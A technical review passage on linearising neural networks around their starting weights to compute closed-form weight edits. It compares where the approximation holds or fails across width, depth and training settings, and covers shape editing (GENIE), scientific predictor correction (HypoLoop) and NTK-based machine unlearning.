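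Curvature error explains only part of the gap. The linearised models did badly even on their own training images, with 42.9% accuracy for the standard LeNet on CIFAR-10 and 54.7% for AlexNet on the snakes. LeNet has too few weights to fit its 500,000 targets (ten outputs for each of 50,000 images). AlexNet has far more weights than its 130,000 targets, but Samarin and colleagues suspect that its Jacobian has too few directions that gradient descent can use. They calculated the Jacobian's effective rank, which largely discounts directions that barely affect the outputs, for 600 images with 6,000 targets. It was far below 6,000 for both networks at every width, though it rose as LeNet widened.

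An editor can use those weak directions by solving the linear system exactly, but this requires a large change to the weights. Raising λ makes the change smaller but leaves some targets unmet.

Samarin and colleagues also followed individual outputs during training on MNIST. At standard width, the outputs of LeNet and its linearisation separated immediately, even though both started with the same weights and saw the same images in the same order. They also did not stay close at three or five times the standard width, but became more alike in wider networks. A formula based on the starting Jacobian would therefore be a poor guide to the result of retraining a standard LeNet from scratch.

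The size of the gap depends partly on the training settings. Samarin and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the real networks their best accuracy, and they acknowledge that a much smaller rate might improve the agreement. Raising the rate for the linearised AlexNet from 0.1 to 1 narrowed its gap from about 25 points to 18. Chizat and colleagues had earlier widened two newer architectures at least sixfold and used output scaling to push them into the linear regime. They found larger gaps on CIFAR-10, of 28 and 34 points.

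The follow-up also reports cases in which the network and its linearisation performed equally well, and one in which a wide linearisation beat the network of standard width. In the 2020 figures, for example, the linearised LeNet at ×60 width scored 65.6% on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary LeNet scored 62.5%. Someone who needs exact edits could therefore replace a small network with a wide linearised one without losing accuracy, but the wide one would have roughly 3,600 times as many weights, since their number grows with the square of the width.

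### Experiments in which the linearisation held

Lee and colleagues had found close agreement a year earlier. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, and its outputs and even individual weights followed the values calculated from the starting Jacobian. They also trained 100 networks with three layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples. The average output and its spread across the networks matched the infinite-width formulas throughout training. Their most realistic test used a residual network, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it. With 1,024 channels per layer, the network learned the full CIFAR-10 dataset, and its linearisation behaved similarly.

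These networks were much wider than a standard LeNet, whose first layer has only six channels. The fully connected ones were also trained on far fewer examples, a few hundred. Lee and colleagues observed that the error grows with the number of training examples and falls with width, so these conditions favour the linear approximation. They also kept the learning rate low. Their theorem requires it to be below 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel table, whereas Samarin and colleagues chose their learning rate for accuracy.

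The residual network is harder to explain this way because it learned from all 50,000 images. Samarin and colleagues point out that its training accuracy seems to have reached just under 80%, and that a gap in test accuracy seems to open towards the end of training. The agreement may therefore hold only until the network fits its data closely.

Finite-width networks can stay in the linear regime, but the usual training settings often push them outside it. An editor with a few dozen targets is closer to the conditions of Lee and colleagues in the amount of data, and a closed-form edit has no learning rate that could be set too high. A long list of inputs to preserve adds data and so reduces the first advantage.

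Lee and colleagues also measured how much the kernel changed in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of digits for about 131,000 steps. The change shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width, faster than the 1/√width that their theorem guarantees. The curvature error in the four-unit example followed the same 1/width rate. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) compared trained networks with their linearisations on held-out data, and again the largest difference in output shrank as width increased.

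Another recent experiment appears to contradict the theory at very large width. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one and two hidden layers of 10,000 units on simulated data. The average errors on new data were 0.207 and 0.192, about three times the 0.063 from regression with the corresponding infinite-width kernels. However, they generated the data from one of those kernels, which gave kernel regression an advantage. Their kernel formula also omits the network's random initial output. Lee and colleagues include it as a separate term, and it adds error on new inputs even when the model is exactly linear. The experiment also did not test the network's own Jacobian, which an editor uses.

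### A stability test for the Jacobian

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested the approximation more directly in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* by measuring how much the Jacobian changes when the weights move. They used a condition from earlier work on natural gradient descent, a training method that corrects each step for overlap between inputs. The condition is directly relevant to editing because, for squared error, a full step of this method is the closed-form edit with λ = 0.

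Let s be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel table JJᵀ, and let J_θ be the Jacobian at weights θ. The condition requires a constant C of at most 1/2 such that

‖J_θ − J‖ ≤ (C/3)√s

for all weights θ within a distance ρ of the anchor, where

ρ = 3‖y − f(X;θ₀)‖/√s

A smaller C means that the network is closer to linear, and C = 0 means that the Jacobian does not change at all.

The condition limits the curvature error. A closed-form edit with λ = 0 is never longer than ‖y − f(X;θ₀)‖/√s, which is a third of ρ, so the whole edit lies inside the region. The curvature error is at most the length of the edit times the largest change in the Jacobian along the edit. Multiplying the limits on these two quantities gives C/3 times the size of the requested change. With C = 1/2, the error on the inputs in X is at most a sixth of the size of the requested change.

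Nobody can check every θ in the region, so Wenger and colleagues drew random weights at distance ρ and calculated

C′ = 3‖J_θ − J‖/√s

A single value of C′ above 1/2 proves that the network violates the condition. The simplest network tested had one hidden layer, with only the incoming weights trained, and had to fit 16 points. C′ stayed above 1/2 at every width tested, up to 10 million units. In this setting, the theory guarantees only that the change in the Jacobian shrinks as width to the power −1/6. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes a millionfold increase in width.

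Networks with three and five layers also failed on the same data, and the five-layer network was further from linear. A WideResNet, a residual network designed to have many channels, missed the threshold by many orders of magnitude on 400 CIFAR-10 images at every width the computing budget allowed.

An edit can succeed even when the network fails this test. In the worked example with a requested rise of 4, C′ is 18/√m, which is 9 at m = 4 and 0.9 at m = 400. The 400-unit network fails the test, although its edit missed the target by only 0.25% of the requested change. It would need 1,296 units to pass. The test is strict because it covers every direction and extends to at least three times the length of the edit, so a narrow failure is little cause for concern. The WideResNet's result is more serious because it violates the condition by so much that the condition gives no useful assurance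 about editing it.

More training data made the WideResNet's result worse. Some of this is unavoidable for any network, because adding inputs to X can never raise s or reduce the change in the Jacobian. This is true whether the editor wants to change the added inputs or preserve them. Near-duplicates are again the worst case. A kernel overlap of 0.99 reduces √s to a tenth of its value for two unrelated inputs.

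The same experiments gave more encouraging results on whether the linear system can be solved at all. The smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at about 500 units in the fully connected networks, and the WideResNet's kernel table was invertible even at small widths. The limiting factor in these tests was the stability of the Jacobian, not the number of weights.

### Kernel change in deep and convolutional networks

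Early studies disagreed about whether widening practical networks reliably makes them more linear. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) found in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* that the kernel theory might apply to some fully connected and basic convolutional networks, but residual networks showed the opposite of the trend it predicts. They attributed this to the combination of skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, and batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the other examples in the batch.

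Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, measured how depth and initial variance affected the kernel's change during training in fully connected networks of width 256, trained on 128 digits. The kernel changed substantially in the high-variance chaotic phase, and more so in deeper networks, but changed little at any depth in the low-variance ordered phase. They noted that Lee and colleagues had mostly tested shallow networks, so the close agreement in those tests might not extend to much deeper ones.

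Many of the ordered-phase networks whose results looked promising for editing had hardly learned anything. At 20 layers, most of them could not reach a low training loss. In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) instead stopped training at a fixed error where the network could reach it. They trained convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels to tell aeroplanes from frogs in 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. They measured the change in the kernel by its rotation, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the kernel tables before and after training. Rotation generally rose with the ratio of depth to width, even in the ordered phase. At 256 channels in that phase, it grew tenfold with depth, while the random variation between untrained networks stayed nearly the same. An editor therefore cannot judge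 how stable a kernel will be in training from how similar it is across random starts.

Rotation doesn't measure changes in the kernel's overall size, which can be large. In the convolutional networks with the lowest ratios of depth to width, the kernel barely rotated, but its total change was about as large as the original kernel. The old table would still show roughly which inputs a gradient step affects most, but not by how much. An editor could correct for this by measuring the new scale. Comparable fully connected networks kept a nearly constant kernel at low ratios, except in the ordered phase, so results from fully connected networks may overstate how constant the kernel stays in convolutional ones. Matveev and colleagues studied only one classification task and used three random starts for each configuration.

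### Forgetting earlier tasks

Training a network on a new task often lowers its accuracy on tasks it learned earlier. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it resembles the unwanted side effects of an edit. Wide networks might forget less, because each task would need only small weight changes and the gradients for different tasks would overlap less.

Wenger and colleagues trained shallow networks of different widths on nine tasks in sequence, each with digits rotated by a different angle. They measured forgetting as the drop from a network's best accuracy on each task to its accuracy on that task after training on the last one. Wider networks forgot less, and the relative change in their weights approached zero as width increased.

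The WideResNets behaved differently from the shallow network. After five passes through the data for each task, the wider ones forgot less, but mainly because they had learned less. After 50 passes, the networks reached high accuracy on each task, and forgetting no longer fell with width. Their weights also moved a long way, even at widths beyond those in common use. But Wenger and colleagues trained the WideResNets with a learning rate of 0.1 and the shallow network with a rate of 0.0001, so the difference in behavior reflects more than architecture and shouldn't be read as a comparison of small and large networks.

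Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) separated these influences in *The Importance of Being Lazy*. They trained residual networks on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and measured forgetting as a proportion of the accuracy first achieved, so that a network could not appear to forget less just by learning less. Wider networks forgot less under the scaling that leads to a fixed kernel, but not under μP, which keeps the features changing at any width. Longer training under the first scaling changed the features more and reduced the benefit of width, which explains the result for the fully trained WideResNets.

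Graldi and colleagues also varied the amount of feature learning continuously, from almost none at 0 to the full μP amount at 1. Forgetting stayed low up to about 0.1 and then rose sharply. The final error, averaged over all five tasks, was lowest at about the same point for every width. When the networks trained on all the classes at once, however, more feature learning always reduced the error. The conditions that limit side effects can therefore make the original model less accurate.

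A wide model is therefore not automatically safe to edit. In one exception, which used larger tasks of 40 classes each from another image collection, full feature learning gave the lowest final error, and wider networks still forgot less. Graldi and colleagues compare this to pretraining, in which learning from varied data makes a network's features more reusable. Results from networks trained from scratch may therefore overstate the risk of editing pretrained ones.

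## Two cases of small networks edited with linear solves

Two papers published in 2026 use linear solves to edit networks far from the infinite-width limit, and both report accurate edits. GENIE reshapes 3D objects by changing only a network's last layer, where the linear model is exact. HypoLoop corrects scientific predictors, and some of its variants also change earlier layers.

### Editing a shape through its last layer

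*GENIE* (Karki, Krishnamurthy and Ganapathysubramanian, 2026) edits shapes stored as neural networks. Each network represents one object, such as the Stanford Bunny, a standard test model in computer graphics. It takes a point in space and outputs the point's signed distance to the object's surface, which is negative inside the object and positive outside. The surface is wherever the output is zero. The networks have 8 hidden layers of 128 units, or about 116,000 weights.

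Let h(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer, so that the output is w·h(x) + b. The editor samples N points in space and stacks their activations into a matrix H with N rows and 128 columns. H is the Jacobian with respect to w, and it does not depend on w. Changing w by Δθ therefore changes the sampled outputs by exactly HΔθ. If y lists the desired changes, least squares gives

Δθ = G⁻¹Hᵀy, where G = HᵀH

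This is the closed-form edit with λ = 0, written with one equation per weight, so G has 128 rows and columns no matter how many points the editor samples. The curvature error is zero at any width.

The edit can still miss its target, because HΔθ is always a combination of the 128 columns of H. The editability ratio is the share of the desired change that such a combination can express:

η = ‖ŷ‖²/‖y‖²

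Here ŷ is the achievable change closest to y. Suppose the last hidden layer supplies only two features, a constant 1 and the input x itself, and the editor samples x = −1, 0 and 1. A requested change of (−1, 0, 1) has a ratio of 1. A request to raise only the middle output, (0, 1, 0), has a ratio of 1/3, and the best available edit raises all three outputs by 1/3. Taking smaller steps or recalculating the derivatives would not help, because the derivatives are already exact and no combination of the two features produces the requested change.

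Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, proves a general version of this limit for networks of any size. Changing a linear layer's weights and bias cannot reduce the squared error below the squared norm of the part of the target outside the span of its features, as long as the earlier layers stay fixed. In GENIE's notation, this lower bound is (1 − η)‖y‖². Reducing the error further requires changing earlier layers, as methods for editing facts in language models do.

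A narrow last hidden layer limits edits even without curvature error, because it provides fewer independent directions. If an editor sampled 60,000 points and asked for random changes at each, the expected ratio with 128 features would be only about 0.002. Real deformations vary smoothly across space and fit much better. Karki and colleagues tested three deformations of each of five simple shapes, and the average ratio was above 0.98 for every shape.

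They then enlarged the reachable set by training networks with several output layers, called heads, on top of the same hidden layers. Different heads learned different deformations, such as bulging or twisting, so the hidden layers had to develop features that could express them. They still computed the edit with a single linear solve.

| Shape | Editability ratio, one head → several | Hausdorff distance, one head → several |
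|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 0.99779 → 0.99998 | 0.075 → 0.029 |
| Cylinder | 0.98375 → 0.99988 | 0.127 → 0.046 |
| Sheet | 0.98232 → 0.99988 | 0.151 → 0.052 |
| Sphere | 0.99543 → 0.99996 | 0.064 → 0.026 |
| Torus | 0.99542 → 0.99952 | 0.152 → 0.095 |

The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either surface to the nearest point on the other. For the cylinder, it fell from 0.127 to 0.046 as the ratio rose from 0.984 to 0.9999. The small rise in the ratio understates the improvement because the ratio compares squared lengths. A ratio of 0.984 leaves an error about 13% as long as the requested change, and 0.9999 leaves about 1%. The ratio is also a poor guide to the worst error on the surface. With one head, the sphere and the torus had almost the same ratio, but the torus's Hausdorff distance was more than twice the sphere's.

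Training extra heads works best if the editor knows in advance what kinds of edit to expect. Karki and colleagues deformed the bunny in two ways in Blender, a 3D modelling program. The first deformation lifted the ears. They trained the network on only the start and end of this movement, and edits to intermediate poses had Hausdorff distances of 0.10 to 0.17. The second deformation pulled an ear sideways, and this time they included several intermediate poses in training. Edits to poses the network had not seen, including one beyond the trained range, had distances of 0.027 to 0.034. These edits were nearly as accurate as the network's reproduction of the original bunny, which had a distance of 0.025.

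### Edits to earlier layers of small shape networks

Karki and colleagues also compared their solve with other methods on six bunny edits. The solve took 0.035 seconds and gave an average Hausdorff distance of 0.034. Gradient descent on the same layer, also fitted to signed distances, took 1.47 seconds for 400 steps and reached 0.066. Both methods fit a model that is linear in the weights, so gradient descent probably did worse because it had not converged.

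Results were much worse when the target was the movement of the surface instead of the signed distance. Even a solve restricted to the last layer gave a distance of 0.189. At a point on the surface, the movement is approximately the change in output divided by the output's slope in space, with the sign reversed. This approximation holds only for small movements, even where the output is exactly linear in the weights. An exact edit therefore requires targets for a quantity that is linear in the weights, just as targets for a classifier should be logits instead of probabilities.

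Using gradient descent to fit this surface target across all the layers ruined the shape, giving a Hausdorff distance of 1.41. Karki and colleagues attribute this to the network overfitting the linear approximation. The result is only weak evidence that linear methods fail in the earlier layers of small networks, because the same target had already given poor results when only the last layer was edited, and this edit used 400 steps of gradient descent instead of a closed-form solution.

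The surface method had worked better in its original form. Berzins, Ibing and Kobbelt (2023), in *Neural Implicit Shape Editing using Boundary Sensitivity*, used networks with three hidden layers of 32 units and changed all 2,273 weights. They solved a regularised least-squares problem for a small surface movement, moved the sample points, recalculated the derivatives and solved again. Large edits took fewer than 15 rounds. The comparison in *GENIE* restricted the method to the last layer, so it did not test the original form. Their work is good evidence that linear solves can guide edits across every layer of a very small network, but it does not show that one solve is enough.

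Changing the network's structure can also avoid curvature error. In a ReLU network, a hidden weight affects both how strongly a unit responds and which inputs switch it on. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these roles by running two copies of the network. A frozen copy determines which units are on, and an editable copy calculates the output using that pattern. The output is then exactly linear in the weights of any one layer of the editable copy, so linear programming can find the smallest change to that layer that meets every target. For a ReLU network, this is equivalent to linearising that layer at its original weights and using the linearised model from then on. The guarantee holds at any width, but the result is no longer an ordinary network, and the editor must run both copies.

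### HypoLoop: linear and non-linear fitting compared

In *HypoLoop*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) edited pretrained predictors for 22 scientific tasks as new measurements arrived in batches. A language model (DeepSeek or Claude) first chose a pool of weights to edit. After each batch, a solver calculated a change to the original weights. Its objective had the same basic form as a closed-form edit's, with an added penalty for changing predictions on reference inputs.

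Five variants replaced the network with its linearisation at the original weights and stayed within the initial pool. Two others, HL-Local and HL-Global, optimised the non-linear network itself with Adam, a common form of gradient descent. HL-Local kept the initial pool, while HL-Global could choose new weights from anywhere in the network. Li and colleagues compared every variant with the best of three controls that used the same measurements: ordinary fitting of a fixed subset of weights with Adam, a correction based on stored errors, and a rescaling of the outputs.

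The results varied between tasks, as Burgers and STEAD show. The Burgers task is based on a standard equation from fluid dynamics, and its predictor has 43,137 weights, with most layers only 20 channels wide. The STEAD task is to predict when the first seismic wave arrives, using a collection of earthquake recordings. Its predictor is PhaseNet, whose standard version has about 268,000 weights according to *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026).

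| Method | Weights available | Burgers, relative error | STEAD, error in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited network | None | 0.082 | 1.43 |
| Best control | – | 0.076 | 0.68 |
| Linear, fixed set of candidate settings | Initial pool | 0.047 | 1.62 |
| Linear, settings adapted numerically | Initial pool | 0.046 | 0.67 |
| Linear, settings revised by a language model | Initial pool | 0.051 / 0.046 | 0.67 |
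| Non-linear (HL-Local) | Initial pool | 0.087 | 0.95 |
| Non-linear (HL-Global) | Whole network | 0.022 / 0.035 | 0.60 / 0.08 |

Where a cell has two figures, the first comes from the DeepSeek run and the second from the Claude run.

On Burgers, the linear variants reduced the error by 33% to 40% compared with the best control. HL-Local, which optimised the real network within the same pool, ended 14% worse than the control and also worse than the unedited network. HL-Global did best, with reductions of 71% and 54%.

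Linear fitting also outperformed HL-Local beyond Burgers. In the DeepSeek runs, linear fitting with the fixed set of candidate settings beat the best control on 12 of the 22 tasks, while HL-Local did so on one. This version of linear fitting was more accurate than HL-Local on 15 tasks, less accurate on six, and tied on one.

The linear and non-linear approaches also differed in their solvers and in how they scaled the penalty on weight changes, so their results don't show that the linearisation described these networks better than the networks themselves did. Linear fitting scaled the penalty by how sensitive the outputs were to the editable weights, while non-linear fitting scaled it by the number of those weights. The loss could differ too, since it was one of the fitting settings. With few measurements to fit, such differences can determine whether an edit helps on new data.

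The Burgers result may also be weak evidence about curvature error. Li and colleagues do not state how many weights the initial pool contained on this task. If the pool was only the last layer, the linear model was exact. *WeightLoop* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier system with the same lead author, reports editing a similar fluid-flow network through a pool of 129 weights, the same number as in the last layer of the Burgers network.

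### Location and fitting settings

HL-Global differed from the linear variants in its fitting method and in its freedom to edit any layer. Li and colleagues separately tested the effect of location by comparing two versions with the same number of editable weights and the same fitting procedure, only one of which could choose new locations as measurements arrived. On the Burgers problem, choosing new locations reduced the error from 0.040 to 0.017 with DeepSeek and from 0.031 to 0.016 with Claude. The fixed locations were near the output, while the new ones were in the first of the network's four Fourier layers, which process the input as a sum of waves. In a network of 61,210 weights for a constrained optimisation problem, choosing new locations reduced the error by only 5% to 6%.

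Much of HL-Global's advantage on Burgers could therefore come from editing an early layer. None of the seven variants combined a linear fit with a free choice of location. Testing that combination would show whether a linear solve fails there.

The linear model can at least help an editor choose which weights to edit. For squared error, the predicted improvement from editing a set of weights is ½gᵀC⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the fitting error with respect to those weights and C is the matrix that the solve inverts. An editor can compare this value across several layers before changing anything. Like the editability ratio, it measures what editing a set of weights can achieve, but outside the last layer it is only an estimate.

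On STEAD, linear fitting with the fixed set of candidate settings had an error of 1.62 seconds, which was 137% worse than the control and worse than leaving the network unedited. Three other linear variants using the same pool had errors of 0.67 seconds, slightly better than the control and much better than HL-Local. Another variant kept the failed method's first edit without updating it and had an error of 0.95 seconds, so the first edit helped and the later refits caused the damage. Since most of the linear variants avoided this failure, linearity alone cannot explain it.

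The task is still difficult for any linear method. *PhaseNet* (2018) describes a network whose final softmax gives the probability of each type of wave at every moment. The predicted arrival time is the moment when that probability peaks. A small change in the weights can make a different peak the highest, which makes the predicted time jump. A derivative cannot capture such a jump, so the arrival time is not linear even in the last layer's weights. The gap between HL-Global's two STEAD results, 0.60 seconds with DeepSeek and 0.08 with Claude, is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single run.

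*WeightLoop* offers a better-controlled comparison of solvers. It gave its own editor and Adam the same measurements, editable weights, objectives and acceptance rules, and the editor's error was 5% to 19% lower on four predictors. Where the output was linear in the weights, the editor calculated the effect of a weight change exactly, so the gains in those cases must come from better optimisation or a better choice of settings. Only PhaseNet required an approximation, yet it showed the largest gain, with an error of 5.25 seconds against Adam's 6.45 on a different set of earthquakes. This result comes from one random seed and a pool of only 27 weights, but it shows that an approximate linear edit can be useful in a modest network.

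### Testing the edit on the real network

HypoLoop uses the linearisation to calculate edits but tests them on the real network. It divides the available measurements into groups, calculates an edit from some of them, applies it to the network and measures the error on the rest. It then recalculates the edit from all the measurements. The new weights replace the current ones only if the error on the held-out groups has fallen by a required margin and the error on all past measurements has not risen too far. *WeightLoop* required an improvement of at least 0.1% and allowed a rise of no more than 5%. PhaseNet kept its existing weights after the second batch of earthquakes and received a new edit only after the third.

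These tests run the real network, so their results include the curvature error. The editor therefore needs no bound on the Hessian or assumption about width, and the linear solve only has to produce good candidates.

An edit that overshoots can often be rescued by applying only part of it. In *HypoLoop*, Li and colleagues prove that, for squared error and a smooth network, a small enough fraction of the calculated edit always reduces the real error on the measurements used to fit it, provided the linear model predicts any improvement at all. For a small fraction τ, the predicted improvement is proportional to τ, while the curvature error is proportional to τ². In the four-unit network, where the target output was 5, applying a fraction τ of the edit gives

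1 + 4τ + τ²

The full edit gives 6, but scaling the edit to 83% gives almost exactly 5. Testing a fraction requires only running the network, with no new derivatives. With several targets, a single fraction generally cannot correct every error, so the editor may have to recalculate the Jacobian.

How well validation catches harmful edits depends on the validation data. The linear edits that made PhaseNet worse on STEAD and the non-linear edits that made the Burgers network worse had all passed HypoLoop's test. An edit can also damage abilities that the validation examples don't cover. Yao therefore proposes a rule that checks retained abilities separately. The editor keeps an edit only if the average gain on held-out examples is large enough and statistically clear, and if performance on the abilities to preserve has not fallen beyond a set limit. Otherwise, the editor restores the original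 weights.

Two edits that each pass such a test can still interfere when added together. HypoLoop avoids this by calculating one new total change from the original weights after each batch, instead of adding another correction to the previous one.

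## Deleting training examples with a single weight update

An editor who can recalculate the total weight change from the original weights can also leave chosen training examples out of the calculation. In an exactly linear model, this gives the weights that training would have reached without those examples. Researchers call this kind of removal machine unlearning. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) traces the demand for unlearning to privacy law, which can require a company to remove a person's data from its trained models as well as its databases.

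Retraining without the data is the safe way to delete training examples, but it takes a lot of compute. Deletion has a clearer standard of success than most edits, because the edited network should behave like the retrained one. Subtracting a task vector is a cruder operation, meant to reverse a whole fine-tuning run.

### Deriving the shift

*Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) used the NTK to calculate a single update from the weights trained on all the data to the weights that training without some examples would have produced. The subscripts r and f mark the examples to retain and to forget. J_r and J_f are their Jacobians at the anchor, and e_r and e_f are the gaps between their targets and the network's outputs there. The kernel table splits into blocks: Θ_rr = J_rJ_rᵀ, Θ_ff = J_fJ_fᵀ and Θ_rf = J_rJ_fᵀ.

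Training the linear model on everything, with squared error and no penalty, ends at θ₀ + J_rᵀa_r + J_fᵀa_f. The coefficients solve two equations:

Θ_rr a_r + Θ_rf a_f = e_r

Θ_rfᵀ a_r + Θ_ff a_f = e_f

Solving the upper equation for a_r and substituting the result into the lower one gives

a_f = M(e_f − Θ_rfᵀΘ_rr⁻¹e_r), where M = (Θ_ff − Θ_rfᵀΘ_rr⁻¹Θ_rf)⁻¹

Training on the retained examples alone ends at θ₀ + J_rᵀΘ_rr⁻¹e_r. The shift from the full solution to this one is

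Δθ = −PJ_fᵀM(e_f − Θ_rfᵀΘ_rr⁻¹e_r), where P = I − J_rᵀΘ_rr⁻¹J_r

The term in brackets is the gap at the forgotten examples, minus the part that training on the retained examples would have closed anyway. P removes every component of the forgotten examples' gradients that would change the output on a retained example. M corrects for the overlap that remains between these gradients after the projection.

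Suppose two examples each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other. Both have a target of 1 and a starting output of 0. After training on both, each output is 1. To delete one of them, the editor calculates M = 1/(1 − 0.25) = 4/3 and a bracket of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The shift lowers the deleted example's output from 1 to 0.5 and leaves the other at 1. The deleted example's output does not return to 0 because training on the other example alone would have raised it to 0.5.

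Deletion is the general closed-form edit with λ = 0. The edit should leave outputs at the retained examples unchanged and move outputs at the forgotten ones to what retraining would give. Near-duplicates make most edits require a large weight shift, but they are easy to delete if their labels agree. With a kernel overlap of 0.99, the output at the deleted example falls only from 1 to 0.99, and the squared length of the weight shift is about 0.005. If the deleted example had the opposite label, −1, the squared length would be 199. Removing a mislabelled near-duplicate is therefore one of the hardest requests for a linear method.

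The formula printed in *Forgetting Outside the Box* has plus signs in front and inside the bracket where it should have minus signs. Both errors come from the proof in the supplement, which starts with outputs minus targets instead of targets minus outputs, reversing the whole shift, and then changes the minus inside the bracket to a plus in its last line. In the two-example case, the printed formula would raise the deleted output from 1 to 2.5. The errors are probably only in the write-up, because in the experiments the shift moved the network's outputs towards those of a retrained network.

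### Testing the shift on image classifiers

Golatkar and colleagues tested the method on two convolutional networks, All-CNN and ResNet-18. They pretrained each network on a dataset with 100 classes, then fine-tuned all its weights on 500 images, 100 from each of five classes. The images were either small photographs from CIFAR-10 or faces from Lacuna-10. They then deleted 25 images from one class. They ran each experiment three times.

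They compared the result with a network retrained without the 25 images and with two other forgetting methods. One continued fine-tuning on the remaining 475 images. The other, Fisher forgetting, added random noise to the weights, with the most noise in directions that matter least to the retained data. They measured error on the deleted, retained and new images, and how quickly the network relearned the deleted ones. They also ran an attack that used the network's outputs to infer whether it had trained on the deleted images.

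The NTK method's results fell within the range of the retrained networks on these tests. Continued fine-tuning did not remove the information, and Fisher forgetting needed so much noise that it also damaged performance on the retained and new images. The most direct evidence for the linear calculation comes from moving the weights gradually along the shift. The distance from the retrained network's outputs fell steadily on the deleted images and was smallest at the calculated end point, while it hardly changed on the retained images.

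The conditions were favourable, with few images and networks that started from pretrained weights. During fine-tuning, a penalty pulled the weights towards their pretrained values, and the running averages used in batch normalisation stayed fixed. Neither network was small, since ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. The experiment is decent evidence that linear deletion can work in a large network with few targets, but it did not compare network sizes.

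The method also needed several corrections, including Gaussian noise that Golatkar and colleagues added after the shift, partly to cover mistakes in the linear approximation. The covariance of the noise is proportional to the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so as in Fisher forgetting, the noise is largest where it least harms performance on the retained data. More noise leaves less information about the deleted images but raises the error on new images. Success on the forgetting tests therefore doesn't prove that the shift alone was accurate.

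The calculated weights also failed to match those that training had actually reached. The main text describes the two as misaligned, while the supplement says that the linear calculation usually found the right direction but too short a step. To correct this, Golatkar and colleagues used what they call the "isosceles trapezium" trick. Three of the corners are known: the calculated end points of training with and without the deleted images, and the actual weights after training on everything. The fourth corner is the estimate of where retraining would have ended. The corrected shift keeps the calculated direction, and its length is

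calculated length + 2d sin α

Here d is the distance between the calculated and actual weights after training on all the data, and α is the angle by which the trapezium's equal sides lean outwards. If d equals the calculated length of the step and α is 30 degrees, the correction doubles the step.

An exactly linear network trained to the same end point would have d = 0 and need no correction. Golatkar and colleagues also got a better direction by linearising at the fine-tuned weights instead of the pretrained ones. In the linear regime both would give the same direction, so the Jacobian must have changed noticeably during fine-tuning.

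The completeness of a deletion also depends on what an attacker can see. Golatkar and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the remaining information about the deleted images. The bound was much lower for an attacker limited to a certain number of queries than for one who had the weights. Many different sets of weights give a large network nearly the same outputs, so the weights can retain information about deleted data that is barely detectable in the outputs.

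The main practical limit is memory. Calculating P requires a kernel table with an entry for every pair of retained outputs, so memory grows with the square of the number of outputs, which is the number of images times the number of classes. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with ten outputs each, the table would have 250 billion entries and take up about a terabyte at 32-bit precision. Golatkar and colleagues kept the experiments small for this reason and said the method was not ready for production use.

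### Training a linear component so that the formula holds

A follow-up with three of the same authors avoids most of these corrections by changing how the network trains. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, assume that some core data will never need deletion. They train an ordinary network on the core data and linearise it there. A separate set of user weights, w, holds the change from this anchor. It learns from the data that users might withdraw, through linearised fine-tuning with squared error and a penalty on the size of w. The loss is exactly quadratic in w, so one step gives the correct deletion:

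w → w − H_r⁻¹g_r

Here g_r and H_r are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the retained data. The curvature error is zero at every width. Setting w to zero deletes all the user data at once.

The equation is exact but hard to solve directly. The experiments used ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, so H_r would have more than 600 trillion entries. The method instead finds the step by gradient descent on a simpler quadratic problem, which doesn't require writing out the matrix. This solution is approximate, so the editor still adds noise, but now to mask the error from solving the equation incompletely rather than the error from assuming linearity.

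The researchers deleted 10% of the user data in several image datasets through ten successive requests. The edited models performed like retrained ones on the forgetting tests. Each deletion took two or three passes through the data, compared with 50 for retraining. The linearised models were about as accurate as fully fine-tuned networks.

That accuracy depended on changes to the architecture. A linearised version of the standard ResNet-50 did only slightly better than a linear classifier on its last-layer features. Replacing its ReLU units with leaky ReLUs, which let a small signal through for negative inputs, improved accuracy. Core data closer to the user's task also helped. For the aircraft task, adding 30% of the aircraft images to the general core data improved both accuracy and forgetting. This is consistent with linearisation working better when the anchor is already near a good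 solution.

A stronger penalty makes deletion more reliable but lowers accuracy. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting* also reports that the earlier NTK method's approximation was not good enough to remove all the information, and that the method was less accurate and needed more computation on larger datasets. It describes direct deletion from an ordinary deep network as unsolved.

### Unlearning comparisons in 2025 and 2026

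Later work treats the NTK shift mainly as a baseline. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) includes it among 23 unlearning methods. In this benchmark, even leading methods worked well in some deletion scenarios and badly in others.

Hsu and colleagues ran a harder test on 11 existing methods, including NTK and Fisher forgetting. They made tiny changes to deleted images and checked whether the edited network still recognised them when a retrained network did not. They found this residual knowledge across existing methods. On CIFAR-10, small changes revealed it in more than 7% of the deleted examples. If the network were exactly linear, the NTK shift would reproduce the retrained network's output at every input, including the altered images. Any disagreement between the NTK-edited network and the retrained one would therefore have to come from curvature error, added noise or an inexact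 solution.

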